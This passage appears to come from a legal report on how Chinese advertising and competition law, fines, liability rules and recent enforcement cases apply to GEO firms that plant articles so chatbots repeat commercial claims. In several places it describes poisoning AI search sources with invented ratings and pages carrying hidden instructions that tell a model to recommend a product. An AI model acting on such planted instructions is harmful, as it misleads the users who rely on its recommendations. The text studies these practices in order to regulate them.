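Losing an account does little harm to a GEO firm that can open another. Fines and damages do more, and they are imposed mainly under the Advertising Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Although neither law mentions chatbots, both apply to commercial claims in any medium, so the market regulator can judge the Apollo-9 articles without deciding what the AI rules require of the service that repeated them.

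It helps to take the questions in this order:

1. Is the content advertising? This decides which law sets the fine.
2. Is it false or misleading?
3. Can readers recognize it as advertising? Even a true advertisement can break this rule.
4. Who invented the claim?
5. Who knew, or should have known, that it was false?

An article that a client pays for will nearly always count as advertising, but an unpaid post by a satisfied customer will not. A chatbot can retrieve advertising as well as commercial publicity that isn't advertising, such as inflated customer ratings on a shop's own sales page. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers this second kind.

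### Where optimization becomes deception

Paying to influence AI answers is lawful in itself, and even the website of the state news agency sells the service. 新华网's *智启生态·可信致远* (2026) describes an event on 22 October at which the site recruited partners to sell its GEO platform across the country. A presenter said that one car client had reached 98% for both overall visibility and appearances in the top three recommendations, but did not explain how these figures were measured. The president of the China Advertising Association complained about corpus poisoning at the same event, and evidently saw no contradiction between that complaint and the sale of GEO services.

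陈 and 朱 judge the conduct by whether the content is true, whether it spreads properly, whether its commercial nature is recognizable, and whether the conduct misleads consumers or harms fair competition. A regulator cannot presume a breach merely because a model recommends the product. Ge proposes similar tests of authenticity, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. Proportionality, the unfamiliar one, might help with a company that posts so many true articles that a search tool finds little else, but neither statute sets a limit on volume.

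A wristband maker may therefore publish accurate battery figures in a format that search tools can easily read, correct an outdated specification, or pay a reviewer who has worn the band and disclose the payment. It may not forge a score or cite a doctor who doesn't exist.

Material is harder to judge when each statement in it is true but the overall impression is misleading. Suppose a manufacturer commissions forty articles about a real fitness band. The articles report that a university tested the band's heart-rate sensor and that sales doubled in a year. Both statements are true, but the articles omit that the university found the sensor unreliable and that sales rose from 200 bands to 400. A chatbot that reads the articles then tells a user that the band is popular and university-tested.

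The law can deal with this because both statutes forbid misleading claims as well as false ones. An article that mentions the test without its result is misleading by itself, so a regulator can act without a theory about AI. The case becomes difficult if each article is only slightly selective and the false impression appears only in the chatbot's summary. 陈 and 朱 would ask whether such conduct amounts to deceptive intervention or systematic misleading. The best evidence would probably be the client's brief to the GEO firm. Forty writers could each choose to discuss the strap without any plan to mislead, but an instruction to keep the university's findings out of all forty articles shows such a plan.

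### The competing laws and their fines

A regulator has several possible grounds for acting against a planted claim, and the fines differ a good deal.

| Legal basis | Conduct | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising Law, Articles 4, 28 and 55 | False advertising | Three to five times the advertising fees, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if the fees are clearly too low or impossible to calculate. In serious cases, five to ten times the fees, or 1 million to 2 million yuan |
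| Advertising Law, Articles 14 and 59; internet advertising measures, Article 9 | Advertising that readers cannot recognize | Up to 100,000 yuan, for the publisher |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law, Articles 9 and 25 | False publicity for one's own goods, or helping another business commit it | Up to 1 million yuan; 1 million to 2 million in serious cases |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law, Articles 12 and 28 | Damaging another business's reputation with false or misleading information | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 million to 5 million in serious cases |
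| Anti-Unfair Competition Law, Articles 13 and 29 | Using data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to disrupt another business's online service | 100,000 to 1 million yuan; 1 million to 5 million in serious cases |

Article 28 of the Advertising Law gives examples of false advertising, and the first is an advertisement for goods that do not exist. The Apollo-9 does not exist, so advertising it fits this example. The law professor Yao Jia, in a January 2026 Global Times report on GEO companies, also cites Article 11, which requires data and statistics in advertisements to be accurate. A forged industry score would break that rule too.

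The current version of the competition law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Unfair Competition Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 15 October 2025. The revision removed the minimum fine for ordinary cases of false publicity, so the range changed from 200,000 to 1 million yuan to any amount up to 1 million. Wei (2025) prints the old and new texts side by side in *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)*, and Managing IP's *China’s amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* describes the change in the same way. The law firm CMS explains that it gives regulators the flexibility to act against minor cases. Serious cases still carry a minimum fine of 1 million yuan.

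The change matters less for GEO than it seems. Article 25 also provides that if false publicity takes the form of a false advertisement, the Advertising Law sets the penalty, and the 200,000 yuan minimum still applies there as a fallback. If a client paid 10,000 yuan for a campaign and the whole amount counted as advertising fees, a fine of three to five times the fees would be 30,000 to 50,000 yuan. But GEO packages start at 9.9 yuan (古廿, 2026, *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*), and a fine of 30 to 50 yuan would be absurd. A regulator would presumably call such fees clearly too low, and the fine would then start at 200,000 yuan, more than the client of the 10,000 yuan campaign would pay.

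The Administrative Penalty Law softens this result. A regulator can reduce a fine for someone who removes the harm, and imposes none for a minor breach that the offender corrected in time and that harmed nobody. Article 32 of the revised competition law repeats this principle. If one act breaks several rules that carry fines, the regulator may fine the offender only once, under the rule with the highest fine. For false publicity before October 2025, the old competition law applies unless the new penalty is lighter. A small business whose case is still open may therefore benefit because the revised law sets no minimum fine.

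The duty to make advertising recognizable applies even if every word is true. Article 14 of the Advertising Law bars mass media from running advertisements disguised as news. Article 9 of the internet advertising measures, in force since May 2023, requires an "advertisement" mark on paid search rankings, and on product reviews, shared experiences and informative articles that promote goods and carry a purchase link. GEO articles often have no such link because they are written for machines to process. Articles without a link fall outside the specific rule but are still subject to the general duty in Article 14.

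Neither text covers what should happen when a chatbot summarizes a properly marked advertisement and drops the mark. The client and the publisher have followed the rules, but the user cannot tell that the claim came from an advertisement. Fining the client for this would be unfair unless it chose the format because it knew the mark would disappear.

The market regulator's provisions on online unfair competition, in force since September 2024, add detail to the competition law. Article 9 lists fake rankings, invented user reviews and manufactured word of mouth as forms of false publicity, so a regulator can cite it directly against a made-up ranking of wristbands. The provisions rely on the fines in the competition law. They predate that law's 2025 revision, which renumbered its articles, so anyone following a cross-reference needs to check which version it refers to.

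### Whether planting articles is technical interference

Article 13 of the competition law is tempting for regulators because its fines reach 5 million yuan and its wording sounds modern. The revision added "data and algorithms" to the means a business may not use to disrupt another business's online service. Yao cites the article alongside the ban on false publicity when she discusses GEO.

But the article applies only if the conduct hinders or damages the normal operation of a service that another business lawfully provides. It lists inserting links or forcing redirects, tricking users into removing software, and maliciously making products incompatible, and a general clause covers other disruption. 陈 and 朱 point out that a chatbot that cites false information has not necessarily been disrupted in the legal sense.

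That seems right for the Apollo-9 articles. The search tool found pages and the model summarized them, as they normally do. A page with hidden instructions for the model to recommend the band is a stronger case of interference, because the firm is trying to control the service's behaviour through a channel meant for information. A program that floods the service with automated queries until it slows down would be a stronger case still. If regulators treated every planted falsehood as interference, they could seek a higher maximum fine, but they would lose cases they could have won as false publicity.

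GALA reports that early proposals in 2026 included adding clauses on AI data poisoning to the competition law. These clauses would be most useful here, where the difficulty lies in the word "disrupt", and less useful against invented reviews, which are already unlawful.

### Dividing responsibility between client and GEO firm

The client is normally the advertiser, and Article 4 of the Advertising Law makes the advertiser responsible for the truth of its advertisements. The GEO firm is normally an agent, and also a publisher if it runs the advertisements on its own accounts. An agent or publisher that knew or should have known that an advertisement was false forfeits its fees and faces fines on the same scale as the advertiser's.

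If the client invents a hospital test and sends the GEO firm a forged report, the client is plainly responsible. The firm may avoid responsibility if it checked the report and the forgery was convincing, but not if it never asked for a report. It would also have to explain why it accepted the claim of "quantum entanglement sensing".

The marketing firm can also invent facts itself. 古廿 describes an international logistics company, founded in 2024, whose GEO firm produced articles celebrating the company's tenth anniversary and claiming it had a factory of more than 200 square metres, when it had no such factory. The firm is responsible for inventing these facts, and 陈 and 朱 reject the excuse that it only provided a technical service. The client is still the advertiser, and the penalty for false advertising does not expressly require that the advertiser knew. But under Article 33 of the Administrative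 Penalty Law, a party is not punished if it can prove that it was not at fault.

A client in that position needs evidence, such as a contract requiring its approval before publication, a list of correct facts, and a prompt demand to remove the false articles. A client that received all the drafts and approved them unread has a poor case, since nobody is better placed to notice false claims about the company, such as ten years of trading when it is only two years old.

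Most cases probably lie between these two, with a client that asks for results and prefers not to know how the firm gets them. 陈 and 朱 would place the main responsibility on a client that orders fabrication or knowingly lets it happen. The terms of sale can be evidence of either. Global Times spoke to a firm that charged 4,000 to 6,000 yuan a quarter in Beijing and promised a top-three place for chosen keywords. Such a promise does not prove fraud, but because AI answers vary, the client has reason to ask how the firm can guarantee a position. At an industry conference reported in 中华网's *共筑AI营销合规新生态* (2026), the researcher Lin Fan argued that clients who insist on quick rankings push GEO firms into breaking the rules.

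Under the competition law, the client commits false publicity because the claims concern its own goods. The GEO firm promotes someone else's goods, so the natural basis for holding it liable is the second paragraph of Article 9, which forbids helping another business with false publicity through fake transactions, fake reviews or similar means. The 2025 revision added fake reviews to that paragraph. Eight invented expert reviews fit the wording well, but a false specification sheet fits less well, although the Advertising Law would usually cover it.

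The seller of a program like Liqing is harder to judge because it supplies the tool but its users run it. If the program automatically adds fictional customers to every article, the seller has designed the fake reviews and should still be held responsible when someone else posts them. This reasoning does not apply to the seller of a program that only improves the user's own text, even if some users lie.

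GEO firms can also deceive their clients. 古廿 reports on a removal company that paid several thousand yuan and posted articles from its own accounts for nearly a month without appearing in the AI's answers. The revised Article 9 protects "other operators" as well as consumers from false publicity, so a GEO firm that advertises results it cannot deliver may break the law even if every article it writes for clients is honest. The client can also sue under the contract.

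CGTN (2026) lists smears among the services exposed at the gala. Article 12 forbids making up or spreading smears, and since the revision it has also forbidden directing others to do so. The ban therefore applies equally to the client who orders a smear and the firm that writes it. The victim no longer has to be a direct competitor. Moving the work abroad does not avoid these rules, because Article 40 covers foreign conduct that disrupts the Chinese market and harms businesses or consumers there.

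An indemnity clause in the contract may decide which company finally bears the cost. It does not bind the regulator.

### Claims by consumers and competitors

The retired woman who paid 600 yuan for a useless band has a better claim against the shop than against the chatbot's provider. Yao thinks a seller may commit fraud if its misleading information led a buyer to purchase, even if the two had no contract when the buyer consulted the AI. If so, Article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law entitles the buyer to compensation for her loss plus three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan for the additional amount. The woman could claim her 600 yuan back and another 1,800.

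The shop may reply that the buyer never read its articles. That defence is weak if the shop commissioned them, because it paid for them to reach her through a chatbot. If the shop only resold the band and knew nothing of the campaign, she would have to rely on what the shop itself told her, and a listing that promised functions the band lacks would be enough to start with.

She may be able to sue the GEO firm too. Under Article 56 of the Advertising Law, agents and publishers share the advertiser's liability if they knew or should have known that the advertisement was false. If the product concerns consumers' life or health, they share it regardless of what they knew. A band sold as a heart monitor for elderly people arguably qualifies, while a simple step counter probably does not. An agent or publisher that cannot supply the advertiser's real name, address and contact details may also have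 to compensate her first, which is useful because the trade is full of anonymous accounts.

Competitors can sue under Article 22 of the competition law for their actual loss or the offender's gain, plus the reasonable cost of stopping the conduct. The earlier version allowed claims for the offender's gain only if the loss was hard to calculate. When neither figure is available, a court can award up to 5 million yuan for confusing trade names and stolen trade secrets, but not for false publicity. A rival wristband maker therefore has to provide a figure for its loss or the offender's gain.

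That number is hard to find. Jiemian's *In China, a new market is emerging to engineer AI's answers* notes that search engines provide data on impressions and clicks, but AI platforms do not. A drop in the rival's sales after the campaign is relevant, but sales drop for many reasons. A smear is easier to connect to a loss if customers cancel orders and cite the false claim. A court order to stop the campaign may help the rival more than damages would.

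### The threshold for crime

Article 38 of the competition law refers criminal conduct to the criminal authorities but does not specify when conduct becomes criminal. Article 222 of the Criminal Law makes false advertising an offence for advertisers, agents and publishers when the circumstances are serious, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Under the prosecution standards that the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2022, the police should open a case if the illegal gains reach 100,000 yuan, if one consumer loses 50,000 yuan, or if several consumers lose a combined 200,000 yuan. They should also open a case if someone receives two administrative penalties for false advertising within two years and then advertises falsely again.

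If each buyer lost the whole price, a client would have to sell 334 useless bands at 600 yuan each before its buyers' losses passed 200,000 yuan. A GEO firm with 200 clients could reach 100,000 yuan in gains much sooner, by earning 500 yuan from each, if its work for all of them was false.

Smearing a business is a separate offence under Article 221 and usually requires a direct loss of at least 500,000 yuan. Someone who takes money for a product that does not exist, with no intention of delivering anything, may also commit ordinary fraud, which has a lower threshold and much heavier penalties. The AI answer does not change any of these figures, though it may help explain how so many people lost money.

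### What the regulator has to prove

For false publicity, a regulator mainly needs the published articles and evidence that their claims are false. It does not necessarily have to show that an AI service cited them or, as 陈 and 朱 add, that a consumer was misled by them. If an inspector asks a chatbot about wristbands twenty times and the Apollo-9 never appears, the client has still published invented reviews. How often the claim appeared in AI answers is relevant to how far it spread, how much harm it did and how large the fine should be.

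This is a great advantage for enforcement, because the articles stay the same each time someone looks at them, unlike the answers. Under Article 16 of the competition law, the regulator can also enter business premises, question people, copy contracts and accounts, seize property and examine bank records, subject to internal approval. Consumers can save the answer and report it, which Yao recommends when a little-known brand suddenly becomes a "top seller", according to the World Internet Conference (2026). If a consumer reports under a real name and supplies evidence, Article 20 requires the regulator to tell them the outcome.

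Technical interference requires further proof. The regulator has to identify the technique, show that the firm used it, and connect it to a change in the service. One bad answer is not enough, because models give different answers to the same question. 陈 and 朱 suggest repeated tests at different times, records of unusual citations, and logs of what the firm published. They warn against simply copying the approach from older search-engine cases, where rankings were easier to observe. They would adapt the evidence to variable outputs without lowering the legal standard of proof.

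### From 3 answers in 60 to 27

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for wristband recommendations 60 times before a GEO campaign, and the client's brand appears in 3 answers. They ask 60 more times after the campaign, and the brand appears in 27. The share of answers that include the brand has risen from 5% to 45%.

Some of that difference could be luck in which answers the chatbot happened to give. The usual approximation first calculates the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary between repeated tests:

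√(0.05 × 0.95 / 60 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 60) ≈ 0.070

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 14 points on either side, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 26 to 54 points. If someone repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The approximation is a little rough because 3 is a small count. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 25 to 53 points. On either calculation, chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

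Both intervals assume that the 60 answers in each round are independent and fairly represent what users ask. Often the answers are not independent: if the tester asked six questions ten times each, the ten answers to one question will resemble each other and contain less information than answers to ten different questions. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, the interval would widen to about 14 to 66 points. The rise would still be clear, but its size would be much less certain.

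The test conditions also have to stay the same. According to 古廿, an answer can change with the model version, the wording of the question, the user's earlier conversation, the search sources, the location and the account, among other things. If a tester uses a new account in March and the client's own account in April, any difference in the answers may come from the change of account.

Even a perfectly run test shows only that the rate rose after the campaign. The provider might have updated its model that week, or a news story might have made small brands more prominent. Testing a comparison brand, a similar product with no campaign of its own, helps to check for such causes. Suppose the comparison brand's rate rises from 6 answers in 60 to 24 in 60, or by 30 percentage points, in separate tests over the same period. The client's brand then gained only 10 points more, and the approximate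 interval for that difference runs from -10 to 30 points, so the client's rise no longer shows that the campaign had any effect.

If the comparison brand stays near 10%, the campaign becomes a much better explanation for the client's gain. But a chatbot may recommend only three products, so the client's gain can push the comparison brand out and make the campaign's effect look larger than it is. Using several comparison brands reduces this problem.

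Publication logs help show whether the articles caused the rise in the rate, which the percentages alone cannot show. If the rate rose on 3 April and the first article went online on 5 April, the articles did not cause the rise. If the rate rose two days after publication and the chatbot's answers cited those articles, the connection is strong. It would be stronger if the rate dropped after the platform removed the articles. The logs also show who posted them, which cannot be learned by testing the chatbot.

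A tester should also decide what counts as an appearance before starting. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) describes brands as competing over how AI search engines represent, cite and recommend them. An answer that warns users against the brand mentions it without recommending it, and a GEO firm that wants to be paid has an obvious reason to count such answers as appearances after seeing the results.

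The rise also doesn't show that anyone lied, because an honest manufacturer could go from appearing in 3 answers to appearing in 27 by publishing its first decent product page. The calculation can support a claim about effect, which matters for damages, the size of a fine and technical interference, but the evidence of deception has to come from the articles themselves.

### The industry's own standards

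The trade has begun writing rules for this kind of measurement. On 16 September 2026, the China Advertising Association of Commerce announced the five standards that Pentzek described that October. Securities Times' *GEO服务告别“无标可依” 行业首份团体标准公布* (2026) gives the fullest account of the standards, which cover terminology, the assessment of GEO firms, pricing and measurement, trustworthy source material, and compliance and security. Those on assessing firms, measurement and compliance are numbered T/CAACCHINA 002, 003 and 005—2026, according to 界面新闻's *深演智能参编首份GEO团体标准* (2026).

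The standards define GEO as work that makes digital content more visible, accurate and credible in generative AI search results. They require content to start from true information, credible sources and users' needs. They forbid hidden instructions to models, keyword stuffing, forged endorsements, hidden text and other "black hat" techniques for interfering with a model's output. Sources receive trust grades, and a person must review all material in demanding fields such as finance and medicine.

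They define nine main measurement indicators, including the visibility rate, and set minimum sample sizes. They also define seven units and five models for pricing. Tan Beiping, who chaired the drafting committee, told Securities Times that this would make it possible to measure and check a GEO firm's results, and would help against firms that promise what they cannot deliver. A client could use such rules to reject a report that contains only three favorable screenshots. But a minimum sample does not replace a comparison brand, and a firm can accurately measure how well a claim has succeeded even if the claim is false.

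Forty-one organizations and 75 experts helped draft the standards. The main drafters include marketing companies, the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and 360 and iFlytek, which have their own AI products. These companies know the trade well and also make money from it. The standards deserve credit for banning techniques that some GEO firms sell, but the drafters had little reason to ask whether the business should be smaller.

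More than one GEO standard has also been called the "first". 中华网 reported that a committee of the China General Chamber of Commerce released one for the retail and distribution trade on 25 June 2026, with three grades of violation. The China Advertising Association, a different body from the one behind the September standards, was still revising its own draft in August, according to 人民财讯. Xinhua's website also says it is leading work on the country's first standard for trustworthy GEO. A firm that advertises compliance with "the GEO standard" should say which one it means.

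None of these documents has the force of law, so a regulator cannot fine a GEO firm just for ignoring one. But a client and a firm can make a standard binding by contract, and the client can then sue if the firm uses hidden text or too small a sample.

A standard can also influence a court indirectly. Article 2 of the competition law requires businesses to follow commercial ethics, and the Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation of that law lets judges consult industry associations' rules to decide what those ethics are. A firm that forged endorsements would find it hard to argue that this was normal practice after its own trade had banned it. Compliance is much weaker as a defence, because using the approved pricing model would not excuse a GEO firm for promoting a wristband that does not exist.

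## What regulators and police have punished

By early December 2026, Chinese market regulators had announced fines of 50,000 yuan each on at least two GEO firms for false publicity. Shanghai police had also caught two men who used AI to mass-produce false stories about carmakers, and a court in Wuxi had awarded damages over AI-written articles that diverted a rival's customers. None of the authorities reportedly relied on the three AI measures in these cases. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty on a provider for a manipulated answer.

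### Beijing Baifu Technology

Beijing Baifu Technology sells AI software and GEO services. On 21 May 2026, inspectors from the Chaoyang district market regulator visited its office and found six plaques on display, including one for the most influential brand in China's GEO industry. None of the named issuers was legally registered, according to 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026), which reprints a China Consumer News report. Baifu told the inspectors it had paid 1,400 yuan for four of the plaques in 2024 and 1,000 yuan for the other two in 2026. It took them down six days after the inspection.

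Baifu's plaques could mislead visitors to its office, but on its website, aimed at a larger audience, the firm also called itself a leader in GEO and claimed to come first when people searched Doubao for related terms. A picture of supposed AI search results showed Baifu with an overall score of 99.6, a market share of 49% and a renewal rate of 99%. Baifu had adapted these figures from other GEO firms' publicity. It then had media intermediaries place them on several platforms to improve its own position in AI answers, the same service it sells to clients.

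The website also presented 20 successful GEO projects for listed companies, online sellers and shops. The inspectors found that Baifu had provided such services to 27 businesses, four of them without a formal contract. Baifu could not prove its claims about the clients' AI rankings.

All of these were claims Baifu made about itself. For its clients, it used Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and similar tools to turn basic information from each client into promotional articles, then passed these to intermediaries for publication. Its contracts promised a place in the top three or top five of the AI results. Baifu did not check whether the articles were true, and it could not give the inspectors supporting documents or the sources of the data. That is a serious failing, but the published account does not identify any false claim about a client.

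The regulator found that Baifu had broken Article 9 of the revised competition law and several articles of the provisions on online unfair competition. It ordered the firm to correct its conduct and fined it 50,000 yuan. Because the regulator imposed a single fine, outsiders cannot tell how much of it, if any, was for the client work.

Baifu accepted the penalty and apologised on 28 June. It said the matter concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client, and that some media had corrected errors in their reports. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the regulator's description of how Baifu handled clients' articles. The firm also promised staff training and several levels of review before publication. 陈 and 朱 think a punished company should get the sites that carry its false claims to correct or delete them, but Baifu's statement does not mention this.

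No action has been reported against the clients, the intermediaries, the websites or the companies behind Doubao and Yuanbao. The regulator had little basis for fining a client without a proven falsehood about that client. It had a better case against the intermediaries that placed the invented market share figure, because advertising agents must verify what they place.

### The Shenzhen firm and a December report

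In October, Shenzhen's market regulator announced a 50,000 yuan fine on a small GEO firm, which IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026) does not name. The firm used a "GEO analysis system" to test how AI models tend to answer and what material they accept. It then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms so that AI services would be more likely to cite its advertising content.

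IT之家 does not describe the regulator's evidence or specify whether the ratings favoured the firm or its clients. The fine was again 50,000 yuan, imposed under Article 8 of the online unfair competition provisions and Article 9 of the competition law. As in the Beijing case, no action was reported against any client, platform or AI service.

The regulator accused the firm of extracting the AI platforms' inclusion standards, but the legal basis suggests that the breach was the invented ratings. A firm can learn what a chatbot tends to cite without hacking it, by asking it many questions. This is ordinary GEO work, and researchers do it too.

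The Beijing decision is weak support for treating planted articles as technical interference. IT之家 reports that the regulator considered Baifu's conduct to have disrupted the normal operation of AI search products, which would support that theory if it were the legal finding. But the fuller account in 每日经济新闻 cites only Article 9 of the competition law, and the fine was half the minimum for technical interference.

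Neither account mentions anyone testing whether a chatbot had repeated the false figures. That omission fits the view that publishing false claims is enough to constitute false publicity.

On 8 December, Nanfang Metropolis Daily ran a headline about a fine on a company that fed AI false information to help its clients with false publicity. That would go further than the Baifu case, where all the proven falsehoods were about Baifu. But the item could be about the October case, since the headline gives no company, regulator or amount, and the newspaper is based in Guangdong, the same province as Shenzhen. It should not count as a third fine until someone identifies the decision.

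### AI-written attacks in Shanghai

The Shanghai case is much larger, though it did not begin with a GEO firm. Two men, Liang and Guo, collected controversial topics about carmakers and had AI tools rewrite other people's articles with invented details. They published stories about falling sales, growing losses and battery fires. A police officer told 环球网 that the AI could leave out the crash that had caused a fire, making it seem that the car had caught fire while driving normally.

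The men ran more than 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers and could produce over 100 articles in five minutes, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). About 700,000 articles drew 80 million views. Carmakers including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo complained to the police, who solved the case on 5 March.

Liang and Guo earned just over 80,000 yuan, or about 0.11 yuan per article, from platforms that reward original content. The platforms paid these rewards only to new users, so the men obtained accounts through illegal channels and dropped them when the payments declined. They posted between one and six in the morning, when they expected less supervision.

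Police suspect the two men of illegal business operations, an offence that covers selling online publishing services for information the seller knows is false, if this disrupts the market. They have placed both men under criminal compulsory measures, which restrict suspects during an investigation and are not a punishment. There is no report of a verdict. Internet Info Agency reported in April that NIO said it would sue for its losses.

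The offence begins at 50,000 yuan in turnover or 20,000 yuan in illegal gains for an individual, and at 150,000 or 50,000 yuan for a company. Liang and Guo earned four times the threshold for illegal gains, but a defence lawyer could argue that they sold no publishing service, because their income came from platform rewards.

The definition fits a dishonest GEO firm better, since clients pay it to publish. If such a firm charged 3,600 yuan per client and the full payments counted as illegal gains, fourteen clients would bring it to the 50,000 yuan threshold. The police would still have to prove that the firm had disrupted the market and knew the information was false. A firm that, like Baifu, never checks its clients' claims could deny knowing.

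The police told the platforms to close the accounts and delete the articles, and joined the CAC's local office in urging them to review what users post. There is no report that any platform was penalized, although the platforms had paid rewards for the articles. In April, the police were still looking for companies that might have been behind the two men. No account of the case mentions a chatbot's answer, but AI search tools could have retrieved any of the 700,000 articles.

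The flow of money in a second Shanghai case was closer to that in the GEO trade. A WeChat account posing as a medical academy's cell centre published an AI-written article about treating kidney disease with stem cells. The article's partnership with a leading hospital, trial data and two recovered patients were all invented. The company running the account wanted to attract patients to other medical institutions it served. Police imposed administrative penalties on the employee who produced the article and the manager who let it appear. 环球网 does not mention any penalty for the institutions that stood to gain.

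Police mostly act against individuals in cases like these. On 18 August, the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases, which Yicai reprinted, of false rumours about companies, mainly carmakers. Two people had used AI to make crash videos. Thirteen people received administrative penalties and one faced criminal measures. The ministry describes all of them as internet users seeking attention or venting anger, and mentions no marketing firm.

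### The nearest civil judgment

No Chinese court appears to have published a judgment on a GEO campaign that changed a chatbot's answer. The closest published judgment comes from the Xinwu district court in Wuxi and concerns ordinary search results. The plaintiff and defendant sold rival software for tracking purchases, sales and stock. The defendant used AI to generate tens of thousands of articles with questions as titles, such as how good a named competitor's program was. People who searched for the plaintiff's software found these articles and landed on the defendant's website.

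The court found unfair competition. According to 央视新闻, it held that the articles had deprived the plaintiff of traffic and possible sales, filled the web with junk and polluted data. Judge Li Hao compared the conduct to painting advertisements on every other company's door. The court ordered the defendant to pay 3,000 yuan. There is no report of a claim against the search service that ranked the articles.

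The 3,000 yuan award is small for a case that the Supreme People's Court selected as a typical example for 2026. The Hangzhou award over AI-generated fake recommendations was 100,000 yuan. The judge accepted that the sum was low but thought the warning mattered more, according to 荔枝新闻's *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026). The defendant had deleted the articles before the AI labeling rules took effect in September 2025, which may have helped it.

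The reasoning could be useful against GEO firms because the court objected to the scale of the publishing as well as its content. The articles covered nearly every search a buyer in that trade might make. But they also used competitors' names and had no factual basis, so the judgment does not make it unlawful to publish many true articles about one's own product.

### How the penalties compare

Several other advertising and competition cases from 2026 help show whether 50,000 yuan is a heavy fine. *AI虚拟人“方桃子”称美瞳“戴一天很舒服”，运营方被罚68288元* (徐, 2026) describes a company fined 68,288 yuan after its AI-generated character said she had worn a brand of coloured contact lenses comfortably all day. 新华网's *市场监管总局公布7起涉导向违法广告典型案例* (2026) covers advertisements that broke rules on public morals and similar matters, and Xinhua reported a set of food cases in September. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration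 for Market Regulation issued CNY 30’000 fine against Hangzhou Boheng* records a fine over the branding of AI software.

| Case | Who faced action | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baifu, Beijing | GEO firm | False publicity | 50,000 yuan fine |
| Unnamed firm, Shenzhen | GEO firm | False publicity | 50,000 yuan fine |
| Carmaker stories, Shanghai | Two account operators | Suspected illegal business operations | Criminal investigation |
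| Software articles, Wuxi | Competitor that published them | Unfair competition | 3,000 yuan in damages |
| AI software branding, Hangzhou | Media company | Unfair competition | 30,000 yuan fine |
| AI presenter selling food, Beijing | Seller | False publicity | 5,000 yuan fine |
| Food sold as a cure, Shenzhen | Seller | False publicity | 250,000 yuan fine |
| Contact lenses, Guangzhou | Company running the AI character | Advertising Law | 68,288 yuan fine |
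| Sexist disinfectant video, Shanghai | Client and its advertising firm | Advertising Law | 800,000 yuan fine for the client; 265,000 in fines and confiscations for the firm |

By these standards, the GEO fines are not unusually light. The seller of the supposed cure paid five times as much, but some of its elderly customers had stopped taking blood pressure medicine and some had suffered brain haemorrhages. Nobody has reported a comparable injury from Baifu's plaques. The two GEO firms paid ten times as much as the seller with the AI presenter. The cases that regulators publicise are also not typical, since fines and confiscations averaged about 4,900 yuan across all 33,754 advertising cases in the first nine months of 2026.

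The regulator may have saved Baifu money by relying on the competition law. Articles that a firm pays intermediaries to publish look like advertising, so Baifu could have faced the Advertising Law's fallback minimum fine of 200,000 yuan. The published account does not explain why the regulator did not apply that law.

But the Advertising Law does not always lead to a large fine. In the contact lens case, the regulator set the fine at exactly the advertising fee, which the company had not yet received. The usual minimum, three times the fee, would have been 204,864 yuan. The regulator evidently reduced the fine, even though the company had also advertised a medical device without the required approval.

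The disinfectant case shows that a regulator can punish a client and its marketing firm for the same advertisement, although it did not involve a false claim. The two had agreed to design and publish the video together. In a GEO case, contracts and approved drafts could provide similar evidence. The Chaoyang inspectors already knew how many clients Baifu had.

Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted by Caixin Global, argues that China's advertising and competition laws date from the era of traditional media and leave liability for GEO abuse unsettled. He wants faster legislation, higher penalties and shared responsibility. The two fines show that regulators can already punish invented ratings and market shares. His argument for shared responsibility is stronger, because regulators fined only one company in each case.

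### Whether 50,000 yuan is enough

The weight of the 50,000 yuan fine depends on what a GEO firm charges. At the quarterly prices collected by China Media Project, a firm would need between two and fourteen clients to cover it in one quarter. Some vendors help listed companies shape what AI services tell investors about their earnings. Caixin Global puts the price at roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter, so one such client would cover the fine in that time. A seller of the 9.9 yuan packages that 古廿 describes would need more than 5,000 sales.

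The chance of being fined matters as much to deterrence as the size of the fine. Suppose an invented score brings a GEO firm an extra 20,000 yuan in profit. If the firm considers only the money, a 50,000 yuan fine deters it only when the chance of paying is above 40%, because 0.4 × 50,000 = 20,000. If the chance is 5%, the fine has to exceed 400,000 yuan, which is well within the existing maximum for false publicity. Nobody has published the actual chance of being fined.

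Bad publicity adds to the punishment. National media reported Baifu's name and its fake plaques, and anyone who asks a chatbot about the firm may now get an answer based on those reports. The Shenzhen firm received the same fine but avoided this publicity because it was not named.

The threat of prosecution after repeated penalties may also be weaker than it looks, because the rule concerns false advertising. It is unclear whether a penalty for false publicity under the competition law would count toward the total.

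Public exposure alone did not stop the trade. 北京青年报 found in June that the March broadcast had made more people aware of the business. Vendors that once offered to influence models' answers were now selling "source management" and more accurate brand recognition. The newspaper published this around the time of the Baifu fine, so its report can't show what effect fines have had. It would be more useful to check whether GEO firms in Chaoyang and Shenzhen have since removed invented ratings from their websites, but no one seems to have done so.

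Two identical fines from two cities do not establish a standard rate. Regulators choose which cases to announce, and other decisions may have received no press coverage. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published cases how many GEO firms regulators have investigated or how much a typical firm is fined.

The lack of a published penalty on a provider is just as hard to interpret. Regulators may not have investigated a provider, or may have found its safeguards adequate. They may also have privately issued a warning or an order to correct the problem, which a chatbot company would have little reason to announce.

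## What publicity campaigns add to the law

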